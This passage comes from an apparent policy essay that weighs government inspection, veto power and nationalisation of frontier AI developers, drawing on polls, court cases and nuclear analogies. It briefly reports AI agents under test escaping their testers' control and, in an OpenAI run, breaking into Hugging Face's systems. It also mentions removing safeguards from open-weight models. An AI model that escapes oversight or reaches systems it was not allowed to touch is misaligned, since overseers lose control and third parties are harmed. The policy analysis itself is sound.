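| $500 billion | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| $5 trillion | $25 billion | $2.5 billion |
| $50 trillion | $250 billion | $2.5 billion |

If the catastrophe would cost $5 trillion, the testing is worth two and a half times what it costs, counting the benefit to all of society, but doing it would leave the owners $7.5 billion a year worse off. This holds even if courts always identify the developer responsible and award full damages. Real courts would deter less, because the victims of an epidemic might never learn which model had helped the attacker. Competition makes the problem worse, since a rival that skips the testing gets to market first.

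The table leaves out some reasons for executives to be careful. They could die in a pandemic like anyone else, and most presumably don't want to cause one. But they would share the danger with eight billion people, while the rewards of moving quickly go mainly to their company.

#### Whether insurance would be enough

Opponents of new controls can reply that the law already deals with dangerous businesses. Courts can punish negligence, and a legislature could make developers buy insurance. Insurers would charge careful developers less and might send their own inspectors, so developers would pay for risks long before any accident. This could work well for an ordinary cyberattack that costs a few billion dollars.

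Insurance fails against the largest harms for the same reason that liability does. An insurer, like the company it insures, cannot pay out more than it is worth, so it limits every policy. American law requires nuclear plant operators to carry insurance and share the cost of one another's accidents, but only about $16 billion is available for any one accident. The operators also need licences and must admit inspectors, so Congress evidently did not expect insurance to be enough on its own.

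When an accident costs more than the company responsible can pay, the government may have to step in, as Japan's did after the Fukushima nuclear disaster. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the disaster at 21.5 trillion yen, several times the pre-accident market value of the plant's owner, TEPCO. By then the state had taken control of TEPCO to keep it from collapsing.

Fines have the same upper limit as damages, and existing fines are far below it. California can fine a developer at most $1 million per violation of SB 53.

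When no payment afterwards could be large enough to deter a company, the harm has to be prevented in advance. The externality argument therefore supports inspection and a veto over models that could do more damage than their developer could pay for. It is a weak argument for government ownership because, although taxpayers could compensate more victims than a bankrupt company could, the officials who approved a reckless training run would not personally pay for the damage either.

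### Means that only states have

A company can be as careful as anyone could wish and still be unable to protect its models from a foreign intelligence service. This gives a separate reason for involving the state:

1. Preventing some catastrophes takes classified intelligence, defences against theft by other states, and lawful force.
2. Only states have all of these.
3. States must therefore take part in protecting frontier models and in deciding whether a developer's security is good enough.

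Theft is probably the most urgent of these problems. Belfield expects companies to need advice and support from intelligence agencies to reach the two highest security levels on RAND's scale. Wiblin thinks it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is already stealing model weights. If so, he adds, it has more extensive access to American frontier models than the American government does. He does not identify a specific theft, though a skilful one might leave no evidence.

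A government's power to use force matters once a theft or an attack is under way. If a thief copies a model onto a foreign server, the developer can ask the server's owner to delete the copy, but American law generally forbids the developer from breaking into the server to delete it. A developer that notices a customer asking how to grow a dangerous virus can close the account, but only the police can search the customer's house.

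#### Lending these means to companies

None of this clearly requires the government to control a developer. Private contractors already build stealth aircraft and handle military secrets. Agencies could give some AI company staff security clearances, help defend the data centres, and act on the company's tips about dangerous customers. Hersman's proposed threat centre, where officials and company staff would work together on shared intelligence, is one way to provide this help.

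This objection answers most of the case for government ownership. It is weaker against the case for inspection, because the government shares secrets only with companies that accept its conditions. A defence contractor has to let officials examine its buildings, computers and staff before it can hold classified material, and AI companies would presumably have to do the same.

Some information is also too sensitive to share. An agency might learn from a spy inside a foreign government that thieves are about to take a particular model. If warning the company would expose the spy, officials may need to order it to cut off access without telling it why. This is a real argument for a veto, but a veto would also make unexplained orders, like the letter Anthropic received in June, more likely. A judge with a security clearance could reduce the risk of abuse by examining the evidence in private.

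Wiblin suggests a more open kind of veto, in which Congress would require companies to fix their security before training more powerful models. Companies would know the standard in advance, and officials would not have to reveal what spies had told them.

A government that has the means to control frontier AI may still be unable to use them well. Between April and July 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) surveyed 111 current and former officials, military staff, and technical and academic specialists. According to *85% экспертов по нацбезопасности требуют надзора за ИИ до развёртывания моделей* (2026), a Russian-language summary, 93% supported some form of regulation and 85% wanted oversight before models reached advanced capability thresholds. But respondents had little confidence that institutions were ready, citing underfunded testing, a lack of independent procedures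 and a shortage of reliable benchmarks for the strongest models.

IST's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that most respondents expect AGI-like systems within a few years, so it makes sense that they want early oversight. With so few respondents, the exact percentages matter less than the fact that people who know government from the inside want it to act early and doubt that it can.

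### Who should decide on risks to everyone

The legitimacy argument would apply even to a company that was rich enough to pay for any harm and had perfect security:

1. People should have some say in a decision that could kill them.
2. The executives who decide whether to train or release a frontier model answer mainly to shareholders.
3. An elected government answers to the public, at least in part.
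4. The government should therefore have the final say on models that could cause a catastrophe.

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) gives an angry version of this argument. He quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, who put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Ackerman writes that most people cannot see inside the companies, so they cannot tell whether the staff are building an extinction machine or committing fraud. He calls control of AI a "sovereignty question" and thinks the government could use the Defense Production Act to seize the companies.

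The argument about consent is strong. If the people building a technology think it has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, it is hard to see why they alone should decide whether to continue. Hubinger's figure is only one researcher's opinion, but the argument works with much smaller numbers, since few people would accept even a 0.1% chance of extinction because a company's board had voted for it.

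The case for confiscation is much weaker. To have the final say, a government needs the power to stop what companies are doing, which it can have without owning them. In 2019 American regulators grounded Boeing's 737 MAX airliners after two crashes, and Boeing's shareholders kept their shares. Ackerman's complaint that outsiders can't see into the AI companies is likewise a reason to inspect them. It is also doubtful that the Defense Production Act allows a seizure, since it mainly lets the president direct contracts and supplies. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authority from Congress.

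Ackerman also accuses Anthropic of thinking a model should be free to kill or seriously injure up to 50 people, because the company's draft bill would let officials block a release only above that number or above $1 billion in damage. This is unfair, because the threshold determines when officials may block a model and does not make it lawful to harm 40 people. The numbers also match those in SB 53, which California's elected legislators passed. It is still reasonable to ask why a company should draft the rule for when the government may stop it.

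#### The companies' own requests

Some AI executives agree that they should not have the final say. Amodei has asked Congress to let officials block unsafe models, OpenAI wants compulsory government testing, and Altman has said that a government project to build AGI might be better. These statements are some evidence for government control, because people seldom ask for limits on their own power.

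The companies' proposals may also be good for business, if expensive rules keep smaller competitors out. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 43% of American adults thought that AI companies' proposals were mainly designed to benefit the companies. Only 9% thought they were mainly designed to protect the public, while 15% saw both motives equally and 33% were unsure. A self-interested proposal can still be a good one, and a legislature can adopt the companies' request for oversight without adopting their draft. Most of the companies have requested inspection or a veto, and Altman was only musing when he talked about a government project.

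#### Property rights and distrust of government

Libertarians reject the idea that the public has a claim on these companies. Senator Sanders proposes 50% public ownership partly because developers trained their models on books, songs, code and other work by millions of people. Baig and Annett, economists who argue for nationalisation, add that decades of publicly funded research made today's models possible. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) replies that every inventor builds on earlier work, and that doing so does not create a debt to everyone who contributed to it. It argues that this gives Sanders no right to veto what Anthropic does.

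That is a serious objection to taking half of a company's shares, but it does not answer the argument from danger. A factory owner who built the factory himself still has no right to poison the river. The case for a veto over dangerous models depends on the harm they could do to other people, so the veto would be just as reasonable if the developer had written all the training data.

A harder problem is that many people don't trust the government either. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that two-thirds of Americans said government policy certainly or probably would not ensure appropriate use of AI. A government may also want control for reasons unrelated to public safety. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* quotes Alex Karp, head of the defence software company Palantir, warning that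 technology companies will bring on nationalisation if they take people's office jobs and refuse to help the military.

The best answer is that legitimacy comes from being able to remove and overrule the people in charge, whether or not anyone trusts them today. Voters can replace a president and courts can strike down an order, but outsiders can't vote out the head of an AI company. This argument supports a government veto that courts can review, but it is weaker for government ownership, which would give one administration both the models and the power to judge them. It also doesn't help people in other countries, who would share the danger but can't vote in American elections.

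#### What Americans tell pollsters

Polls with fair questions help to show whether people would accept a policy, though they cannot prove that it is right. The results can depend heavily on the alternatives offered. *AI Toplines* (2026), a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which favours stronger safeguards, asked about a temporary ban on building more powerful systems. When the only alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban, but only 21% did when the alternative was compulsory "guardrails".

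The most relevant questions from the two June polls are these:

| Poll | What it asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AIPI, 1,007 likely voters | Should companies choose whether the government tests their most advanced models, or "be required to submit them" before release? | Required 65%, voluntary 22%, not sure 14% |
| AIPI | Should safety standards be "company-led", with companies evaluating themselves, or "government-led"? | Government 62%, companies 24%, not sure 14% |
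| Verasight, 1,690 adults | Should the federal government have authority to block an AI system's release "if it is found to pose a risk"? | Support 81%, oppose 19% |
| Verasight | In safety disputes, who "should generally have the final say"? | Government 49%, companies 15%, not sure 35% |
| Verasight, sample split in half | Should AI companies transfer half their stock "to a fund owned by the American public"? | Support 69% when the question named no senator, 64% when it named Sanders |

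Verasight found that 83% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans support a blocking power. The overall figure of 81% probably overstates how settled people's views are, because the question offered no "not sure" option and described a system already found to be risky. When Verasight asked more generally who should have the final say, a third of respondents were unsure, but those with an opinion favoured the government by more than three to one.

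People are much less willing to leave safety to the government alone. In Verasight's April poll, *91% of U.S. Voters Want AI Regulated* (2026), 43% of voters said the companies should be responsible for AI safety, 28% said the government and 26% said an independent third party. In December 2025, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* found that 28% of voters thought the technology industry should oversee AI, while 26% chose state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. In May 2026, Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* reported that 54% gave the industry "a great deal of responsibility" and 51% gave the federal government the same. Respondents could choose both.

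CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that Americans wanted companies and the government to manage AI together, and to slow it down without stopping it. In October, Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reported on an AP-NORC poll in which about eight in ten respondents called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. These results are compatible, since someone can expect Boeing to build safe aircraft and still want officials to be able to ground them.

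None of these polls included a question about full nationalisation. The stock question comes closest, but it described a publicly owned fund and did not mention voting rights or government managers. A respondent could support the fund just to get a share of the profits.

### Nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens

Supporters of control often point out that no government lets private companies do as they like with plutonium or smallpox:

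1. Governments strictly control nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens because a small amount in the wrong hands could kill a great many people.
2. Frontier AI could be about as dangerous, and governments could control it in similar ways.
3. Governments should therefore control frontier AI about as strictly.

Baig and Annett compare AI with nuclear technology, which can be used to power cities or to destroy them. The second premise is the weak one because it treats AI as a single thing, when the chips and data centres that produce a model are very different from the finished weights.

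| | Nuclear material | Dangerous pathogens | AI chips and data centres | Copied model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical scarcity | High: enriching uranium takes a large plant | Varies: many occur in nature, but only two laboratories officially hold smallpox | High: few companies can make the best chips | None |
| Ease of copying | Nobody can copy it | A trained person can grow more from a small sample | Hard: chip factories take years to build | Anyone with the file can copy it in minutes or hours |
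| Civilian use | Electricity and medicine | Vaccine and disease research | Most online services, as well as AI | Programming, research and ordinary office work |
| Detectability | Fairly high: inspectors can measure it and spot missing amounts | Low: a small laboratory looks ordinary | High for large sites, lower for scattered chips | Very low |

The analogy works well for large data centres. In 2024 Belfield projected that a single frontier training run might need 5 gigawatts of power by 2030, as much as a city of a million people. He thought international rules could focus on the 5 to 10 largest companies. Inspectors would find such a site more easily than a hidden enrichment plant.

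The comparison with uranium fails once somebody has copied the weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a drive smaller than a phone. Pathogens are a closer comparison because they also multiply, but somebody has to grow them and keep them alive. A thief would still need good chips to run a large model, but he could rent them, and the low cost of UK AISI's simulated attacks suggests that the rent would not stop him.

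#### Fences around something that leaks

The Business Times objects that a government can restrict access to uranium but not to code. Know-how and freely downloadable models have already spread across thousands of researchers and many countries. The objection is right about those models, because government control cannot recall them.

Frontier models are easy to copy, but each new one starts out on one company's computers, where officials can still inspect it or forbid its release. The ease of copying is therefore a reason for governments to act early, as they do when they check a laboratory before it receives a dangerous pathogen.

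Adam Thierer observes in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution, especially in information and communications, has led to calls for central control or government ownership in the name of safety, security or jobs. On this view, AI may resemble the printing press more than the atomic bomb. That is a good reason to demand evidence of danger before imposing controls, but past false alarms do not show that this one is false. Unlike the printing press, AI could break into another company's computers.

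Even where the comparison with nuclear technology works, it supports a weaker form of government control than nationalisation. In 1946 Congress gave the American government a monopoly over nuclear material and the plants that produced it. In 1954 it let private companies build and run reactors under licence, and in 1964 it let them own the fuel as well, but the government kept the weapons. Companies and universities in the United States can likewise keep dangerous pathogens if they register, admit inspectors and let the FBI check their staff.

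A general-purpose model used by hundreds of millions of people is more like a power station than a warhead, so the closest precedent is licensing with regular inspection. The case for state ownership would be stronger for a model built as a weapon. The Business Times reaches a similar conclusion. It rejects nationalisation for almost the whole industry, but calls for compulsory tests and certification before high-risk systems go into use, and would have the state "hold the keys" to the few that could cause a meltdown.

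## The case against government control

If the state controlled access to the most dangerous models, particular officials would decide when to grant it. Opponents of government control fear that those officials would abuse this power, lack the skill to use it, or protect the biggest developers from competition. They also doubt that control in one country makes anyone safer while developers elsewhere continue their work. Most of these objections are much stronger against government ownership than against inspection, and their strength against a government veto is somewhere in between.

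### Abuse of power

The most serious objection concerns what a government might do with the models:

1. A government that commands the strongest models could use them to spy on citizens, punish critics or overpower rivals.
2. Officials sometimes use a power that they received for one purpose against people who displease them.
3. Courts, legislatures and other checks might not stop them in time.
4. Governments should therefore not command the strongest models.

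Amodei supports the first premise in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, although he wants officials to be able to block models. A fully automated drone force might carry out an unlawful order that soldiers might refuse. A model built for surveillance could work out intimate details of everyone's life from information already widely available. Rulers have usually needed the help of many people to oppress a country, and with AI they could need the help of far fewer.

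#### Anthropic and the Defense Department

A dispute in early 2026 tested the second premise. Anthropic held a $200 million contract with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The company refused to allow its Claude models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The department demanded permission for "all lawful use", and Anthropic would not agree, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026).

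President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. They also told every federal agency to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

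The government had a reasonable complaint. As *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues for the America First Policy Institute, a military cannot easily rely on a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses of its product. A Pentagon spokesman quoted by radio station WFMD said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement.

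But the department could have dealt with an unsuitable supplier by buying from someone else. When Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the label in March, she said the government was free to stop using Claude but seemed to be punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, DW reported. In August she ruled that officials had wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

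The dispute is good evidence that officials may turn an existing power against a developer that annoys them. It is weaker evidence against a safety law, because the government used purchasing law, which it would have had even if Congress had never considered a veto. It counts most heavily against government ownership, because a government that owned Anthropic could have ordered the staff to remove the limits instead of having to argue with the company, and later with judges, as a customer.

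#### How well the checks worked

The government had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, and the courts rejected only one of the labels. Lin set aside the first, which was applied under a law that defines a supply-chain risk as sabotage or subversion by an adversary. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second by two votes to one. That label rests on a law about the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product, and the majority reasoned that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

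On that reading, almost any safeguard could justify a label. Seventeen former national security officials told the court in October that the ruling would let any administration punish companies that fall out of favour, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They noted that Hegseth had announced his decision four days before issuing the formal finding meant to justify it.

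The full appeals court may still overturn the ruling. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, counts three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed decisions favouring the executive, and thinks it will probably rehear this one. On November 18, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) says the government "only had to win once". Nine months after the first announcement, the case is still open.

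Congress could solve the problem more cleanly by rewriting the broader statute to cover only adversaries or suppliers acting in bad faith. However, AI legislation has largely stalled under Republicans who follow Trump's lead, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Democrats take over both chambers in January, but Trump could veto a limit on his own administration's power. A legislature therefore has the most influence before it grants a power, when it can still attach conditions.

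Keeping several independent developers protects ordinary customers, who can switch if officials press one company to censor its model. It does less to restrain the military, because the Pentagon needs only one developer willing to drop its limits.

Purpose limits restrict what officials may use a power for. Amodei would confine the blocking power to the four dangers that Anthropic's framework covers, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. A judge could then strike down an order unrelated to those risks. However, officials can interpret a purpose broadly. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute points out that the Trump administration used its special stake in US Steel to keep an unprofitable Illinois plant open, although it had justified the stake as a national-security measure.

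The government's uses of AI need limits too. A promise to stay within "all lawful use" protects citizens only as far as the law does, and Amodei notes that civil-liberties law does not account for machines that can infer so much from public information.

Freedom Bunker reports a complaint from Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch. This is a little unfair, since Anthropic's June framework includes court review and emergency orders that expire, though only as options. The Defense Department case is a strong reason to make them compulsory.

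With those protections, a narrow veto seems tolerable. The protections would help much less if the government owned the models, because many abuses would then happen inside the government, and no company would be in a position to sue. Inspection gives officials the least power to abuse, but it still carries some risk. The NSA helps choose which models the government tests, and a spy agency that tests models also learns which ones would be most useful for spying.

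### Competence and speed

Honest officials could still do the job badly:

1. Overseeing frontier AI takes rare experts who can reach a decision within weeks.
2. Agencies cannot match the companies' pay, and they take years to write rules.
3. They will therefore delay safe models, miss dangerous ones, or both.
4. Developers should therefore make the decisions themselves.

In the United States, the second premise is hard to dispute. CAISI's $10 million a year would pay for only about 33 people at a full cost of $300,000 each, with nothing left for computing. Mehta adds that the government redirected CAISI in 2025 towards standards and innovation, and that its evaluations concentrate on demonstrable cyber, biological and chemical risks, a list that does not include loss of control, the danger in the July breach.

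Rules are slow as well. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce its duties on general-purpose models until August 2026. If the length of task a model can complete doubles every *d* months, then during *t* months of rule-making

*growth in task length = 2^(t/d)*

UK AISI's February estimate for cyber tasks was a doubling every 4.7 months. The table shows what would happen if that trend continued.

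| Time taken to write the rule | Growth in the length of cyber task |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.6 times |
| 1 year | 5.9 times |
| 2 years | 34 times |

A rule that listed particular skills or tests could be out of date before it took effect. Amodei also concedes that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs, and that a technology's effects may become clear only when it is too late to manage them easily. A legislature cannot avoid both problems, because waiting for better information increases the risk of acting too late.

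David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, predicts that compulsory testing before release would create long queues. In Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he calls it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans wait for driving licences, and says the federal agencies for aviation and medicines take years to approve new products.

If officials had to test each frontier model before release, a queue could form. Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker. A single team testing them one at a time, for 30 days each, would have needed four months. More teams would shorten the wait, as would exempting minor variants of a model that officials had already tested.

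#### Agencies that built the skill

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) supports Sacks's argument less well than he suggests. Much of the time it takes to bring a new drug to market is spent on the company's own clinical trials. The agency's review became much faster after 1992, when Congress let it charge drug companies fees and use the money to hire reviewers. The median approval time for standard drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. But an agency that depends on fees from an industry has a reason to keep that industry happy.

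Britain built an AI testing agency from almost nothing. When the investor Ian Hogarth took charge of UK AISI's predecessor in June 2023, his department had, by his account, one full-time frontier AI researcher. By 2025 AISI reported having more than 100 technical staff, and its budget is now roughly $80 million a year, about eight times CAISI's. Its tests have since supplied much of the public evidence on AI-enabled cyberattacks. Even with this expertise, it lost control of some agents it was testing.

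An agency also has to survive changes of government. Mehta gives the example of American financial regulators, who in 2023 tightened their system for choosing which companies need extra supervision and in 2026 proposed to reverse part of the change.

The conclusion that developers should decide depends on the doubtful assumption that they will do better than governments. OpenAI had plenty of money and talent, yet its staff let an earlier ExploitGym run continue after an alert on June 27, two weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face.

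The argument from competence is therefore mainly a reason to pay for good inspectors. It is also a reason to give government the power to block models rather than require approval for every one, because a small agency can then concentrate on the few models that worry it most.

The case is much stronger against state ownership, since the state would have to build frontier models as well as test them. In a column summarised by TBPN Digest's *How to Lose the AI Arms Race* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen argues that a top-down state project built the atomic bomb but private companies built the strongest AI models, even in China. In a column for The Straits Times, Vikram Khanna expects state ownership to make AI slower and less capable, though perhaps safer. People who think development is already too fast might accept that, as long as rival countries did not use the time to overtake.

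### Regulatory capture

Regulation can hurt competition even if the agency is honest and skilled:

1. Tests, audits and legal advice cost a small developer almost as much as a large one.
2. Large developers can afford them, and also help to write the rules.
3. The rules will therefore protect large developers from new competitors, whether or not they make anyone safer.
4. Competition and lawsuits are therefore a better way to discipline the industry.

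If compliance cost $25 million a year, a developer with $25 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1% of that revenue on it, while a start-up with $50 million would spend half.

In October 2025, after Anthropic had supported California's SB 53, Sacks accused it of seeking this advantage, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He made a similar accusation the day after Amodei's first essay on pacing, in a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI "are the frontier", he wrote, so they could slow down without anyone's permission. In his view, they really wanted a cartel, an approval process that would override product liability, and friendly evaluators to police competitors who were not at the frontier.

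The classic example of regulatory capture is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airlines' routes and fares and in 40 years never approved a new trunk carrier, according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). The article quotes the economist Alfred Kahn, who wrote that a commission responsible for an industry's performance comes to identify the public interest with that of the existing companies. President Carter later asked Kahn to deal with the board, and Kahn concluded that only abolishing it would work.

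But the Federal Aviation Administration continued to regulate safety after the board was abolished. Kahn's reforms are therefore a good precedent for denying an AI agency any say over prices or how many companies may compete, but a weak one for having no safety regulator.

Sacks's complaint about liability has weakened since September, because Amodei's November principles would leave companies that obey the law liable for carelessness. A developer still couldn't pay more in damages than it is worth. Sacks also seems to have underestimated the competition. By November Google was claiming first place on an index of coding agents, so if only OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed down, another leading developer would have continued at full speed.

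Some critics go further and treat the safety warnings as a sales tactic. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Anthropic's leaders "aren't faking it". That may well be right, but sincere people can still write rules that favour their own company. Critics also point to personal and financial ties between Anthropic and its evaluators (for example, *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* in The American Conservative). Those ties are a good reason for a public body to choose the evaluators.

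#### What size thresholds leave out

Supporters of regulation usually answer the capture argument by exempting small companies. Under the thresholds in Anthropic's framework, which Quartz (2026) reported, most start-ups would pay nothing. But a company whose yearly AI revenue crossed the $500 million threshold could suddenly face the whole $25 million bill in the example above, so a legislature would do better to phase the duties in.

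A more generous exemption leaves more of the danger unregulated. Thresholds miss the well-funded start-up that publishes a powerful model, as well as people who cheaply remove the refusals from someone else's open-weight model. No agency could inspect everyone who might do this, but an agency could require the original developer to test a version without safeguards before publishing the weights, on the assumption that somebody will soon make one.

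A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, and the result may be more capable than its computing budget suggests. Only testing the model's capabilities would reveal this. If the government paid for that test, a small developer would lose some time but would not face the fixed cost that worries Sacks.

Regulatory capture is a strong argument against making every developer seek approval, but a weak one against inspecting only the few richest companies. As an argument against a government veto, its strength is somewhere in between, depending on which developers would have to pay to meet officials' requirements. Public ownership could make capture worse, because a government with shares in one developer would have its own reason to hold back that developer's competitors.

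### Displacement abroad and to open models

The fourth objection is that control at home may achieve little in a world of many developers:

1. A country's rules have little effect on developers outside it.
2. Foreign and open-weight developers are only months behind.
3. Attackers will therefore soon get dangerous capabilities whatever one country does.
4. Control mainly costs that country its lead.

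In Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*, Sacks says of China that "if we just pause all development, they will race ahead". Thierer (2025) told Congress in April that he was stunned by how fast China had caught up. Recent estimates of the gap are all short, though they measure different things.

| Estimate | Gap | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | Cyber skills of the best open-weight and closed models |
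| Amodei, November 2026 | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months | Chinese and leading American models |
| Townhall, September 2026 | About 4 months | Meta's open models and the best closed ones |

AISI's figure is the most reliable because it comes from repeated tests. Townhall gives no source for its estimate, and Amodei's is an executive's judgement.

This objection matters more for some kinds of control than for others. Inspection need not slow a developer. A 30-day hold on a release uses up between a seventh and a quarter of the lag that AISI measured, but the developer can keep working and give defenders early access. If foreign developers improve their models partly by training on the answers of American models, the hold delays them too. The objection applies more strongly to limits on training, because they slow the leader's research while others continue. Government ownership would help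 only if the state could build models faster than private companies, which Cowen doubts.

#### Whether a few months are useful

For cyberattacks, a few months can make a large difference. Once repairs were available, organisations took about 55 days to fix half of a set of flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, according to Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches. About 8% were still open after a year. A lag of four to seven months is therefore enough for most organisations to install a repair, if someone finds the flaw and writes the repair early. The slowest would still be vulnerable when an equivalent open-weight model appeared.

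Months of preparation would help less against a biological attack. Even the first COVID-19 vaccines, which were developed exceptionally fast, were approved about 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence was published. Suppliers of genetic material could tighten their checks on customers within months, but no country could prepare a vaccine against every virus that a model might help someone make.

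For loss of control, the third premise is the weak one, because much of the danger comes from accidents inside particular companies. If an American inspector had stopped OpenAI's test in July, that would not have led a Chinese developer to carry out the same attack on Hugging Face a few months later. Domestic rules can prevent accidents at domestic companies even though they cannot prevent those at foreign ones.

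### Thierer's alternatives to political control

Thierer's general case starts from the idea that markets discover which designs and companies will work, which nobody knows in advance. Some of today's leading AI companies were unknown a few years ago. If developers need officials' approval or money, he expects them to spend their effort pleasing politicians. He makes this argument against minority stakes and profit-sharing "partnerships" as well as outright nationalisation, and he also objects to the licensing and long reviews he expects to come with them.

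Thierer's warning about free speech is the most troubling for supporters of a veto. People increasingly use AI models to find and understand information, so anyone who influences a model also influences what people read. He reports that Brendan Carr, who chairs the Federal Communications Commission, threatened broadcasters' licences because he disliked their coverage of the Iran war. Officials with a veto over AI models could similarly hint that a more flattering model would pass its tests sooner, without issuing an order that a judge could review. Published test results and fixed deadlines would make such pressure easier to spot, and a statute could forbid officials from considering the political opinions in a model's output.

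Thierer prefers broad-based taxes and regulations to political control. In testimony to Congress, Thierer also asked for one national policy instead of many state rules, and has argued that existing laws, such as those on discrimination and data security, already cover AI.

Taxes are a good alternative to a public stake for sharing AI's profits, because the government could collect the money without becoming an owner. But taxes would not stop an attack. Laws that apply to everyone can punish a hacker or a careless company, but usually only after the harm is done. Calling for a single national policy doesn't settle how much control the government should have, because that policy could be strict or lax.

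Breakthrough Journal shares Thierer's distrust of apocalyptic claims but accepts a larger role for government. Its contributors think AI brings real risks that governments must address, and they expect the necessary measures to be more familiar and less sweeping than either side supposes. One such measure would require any company to report promptly when its software breaks into someone else's computers. This rule would not single out any technology and would have covered the Hugging Face breach, but it would not have let anyone outside OpenAI stop the test.
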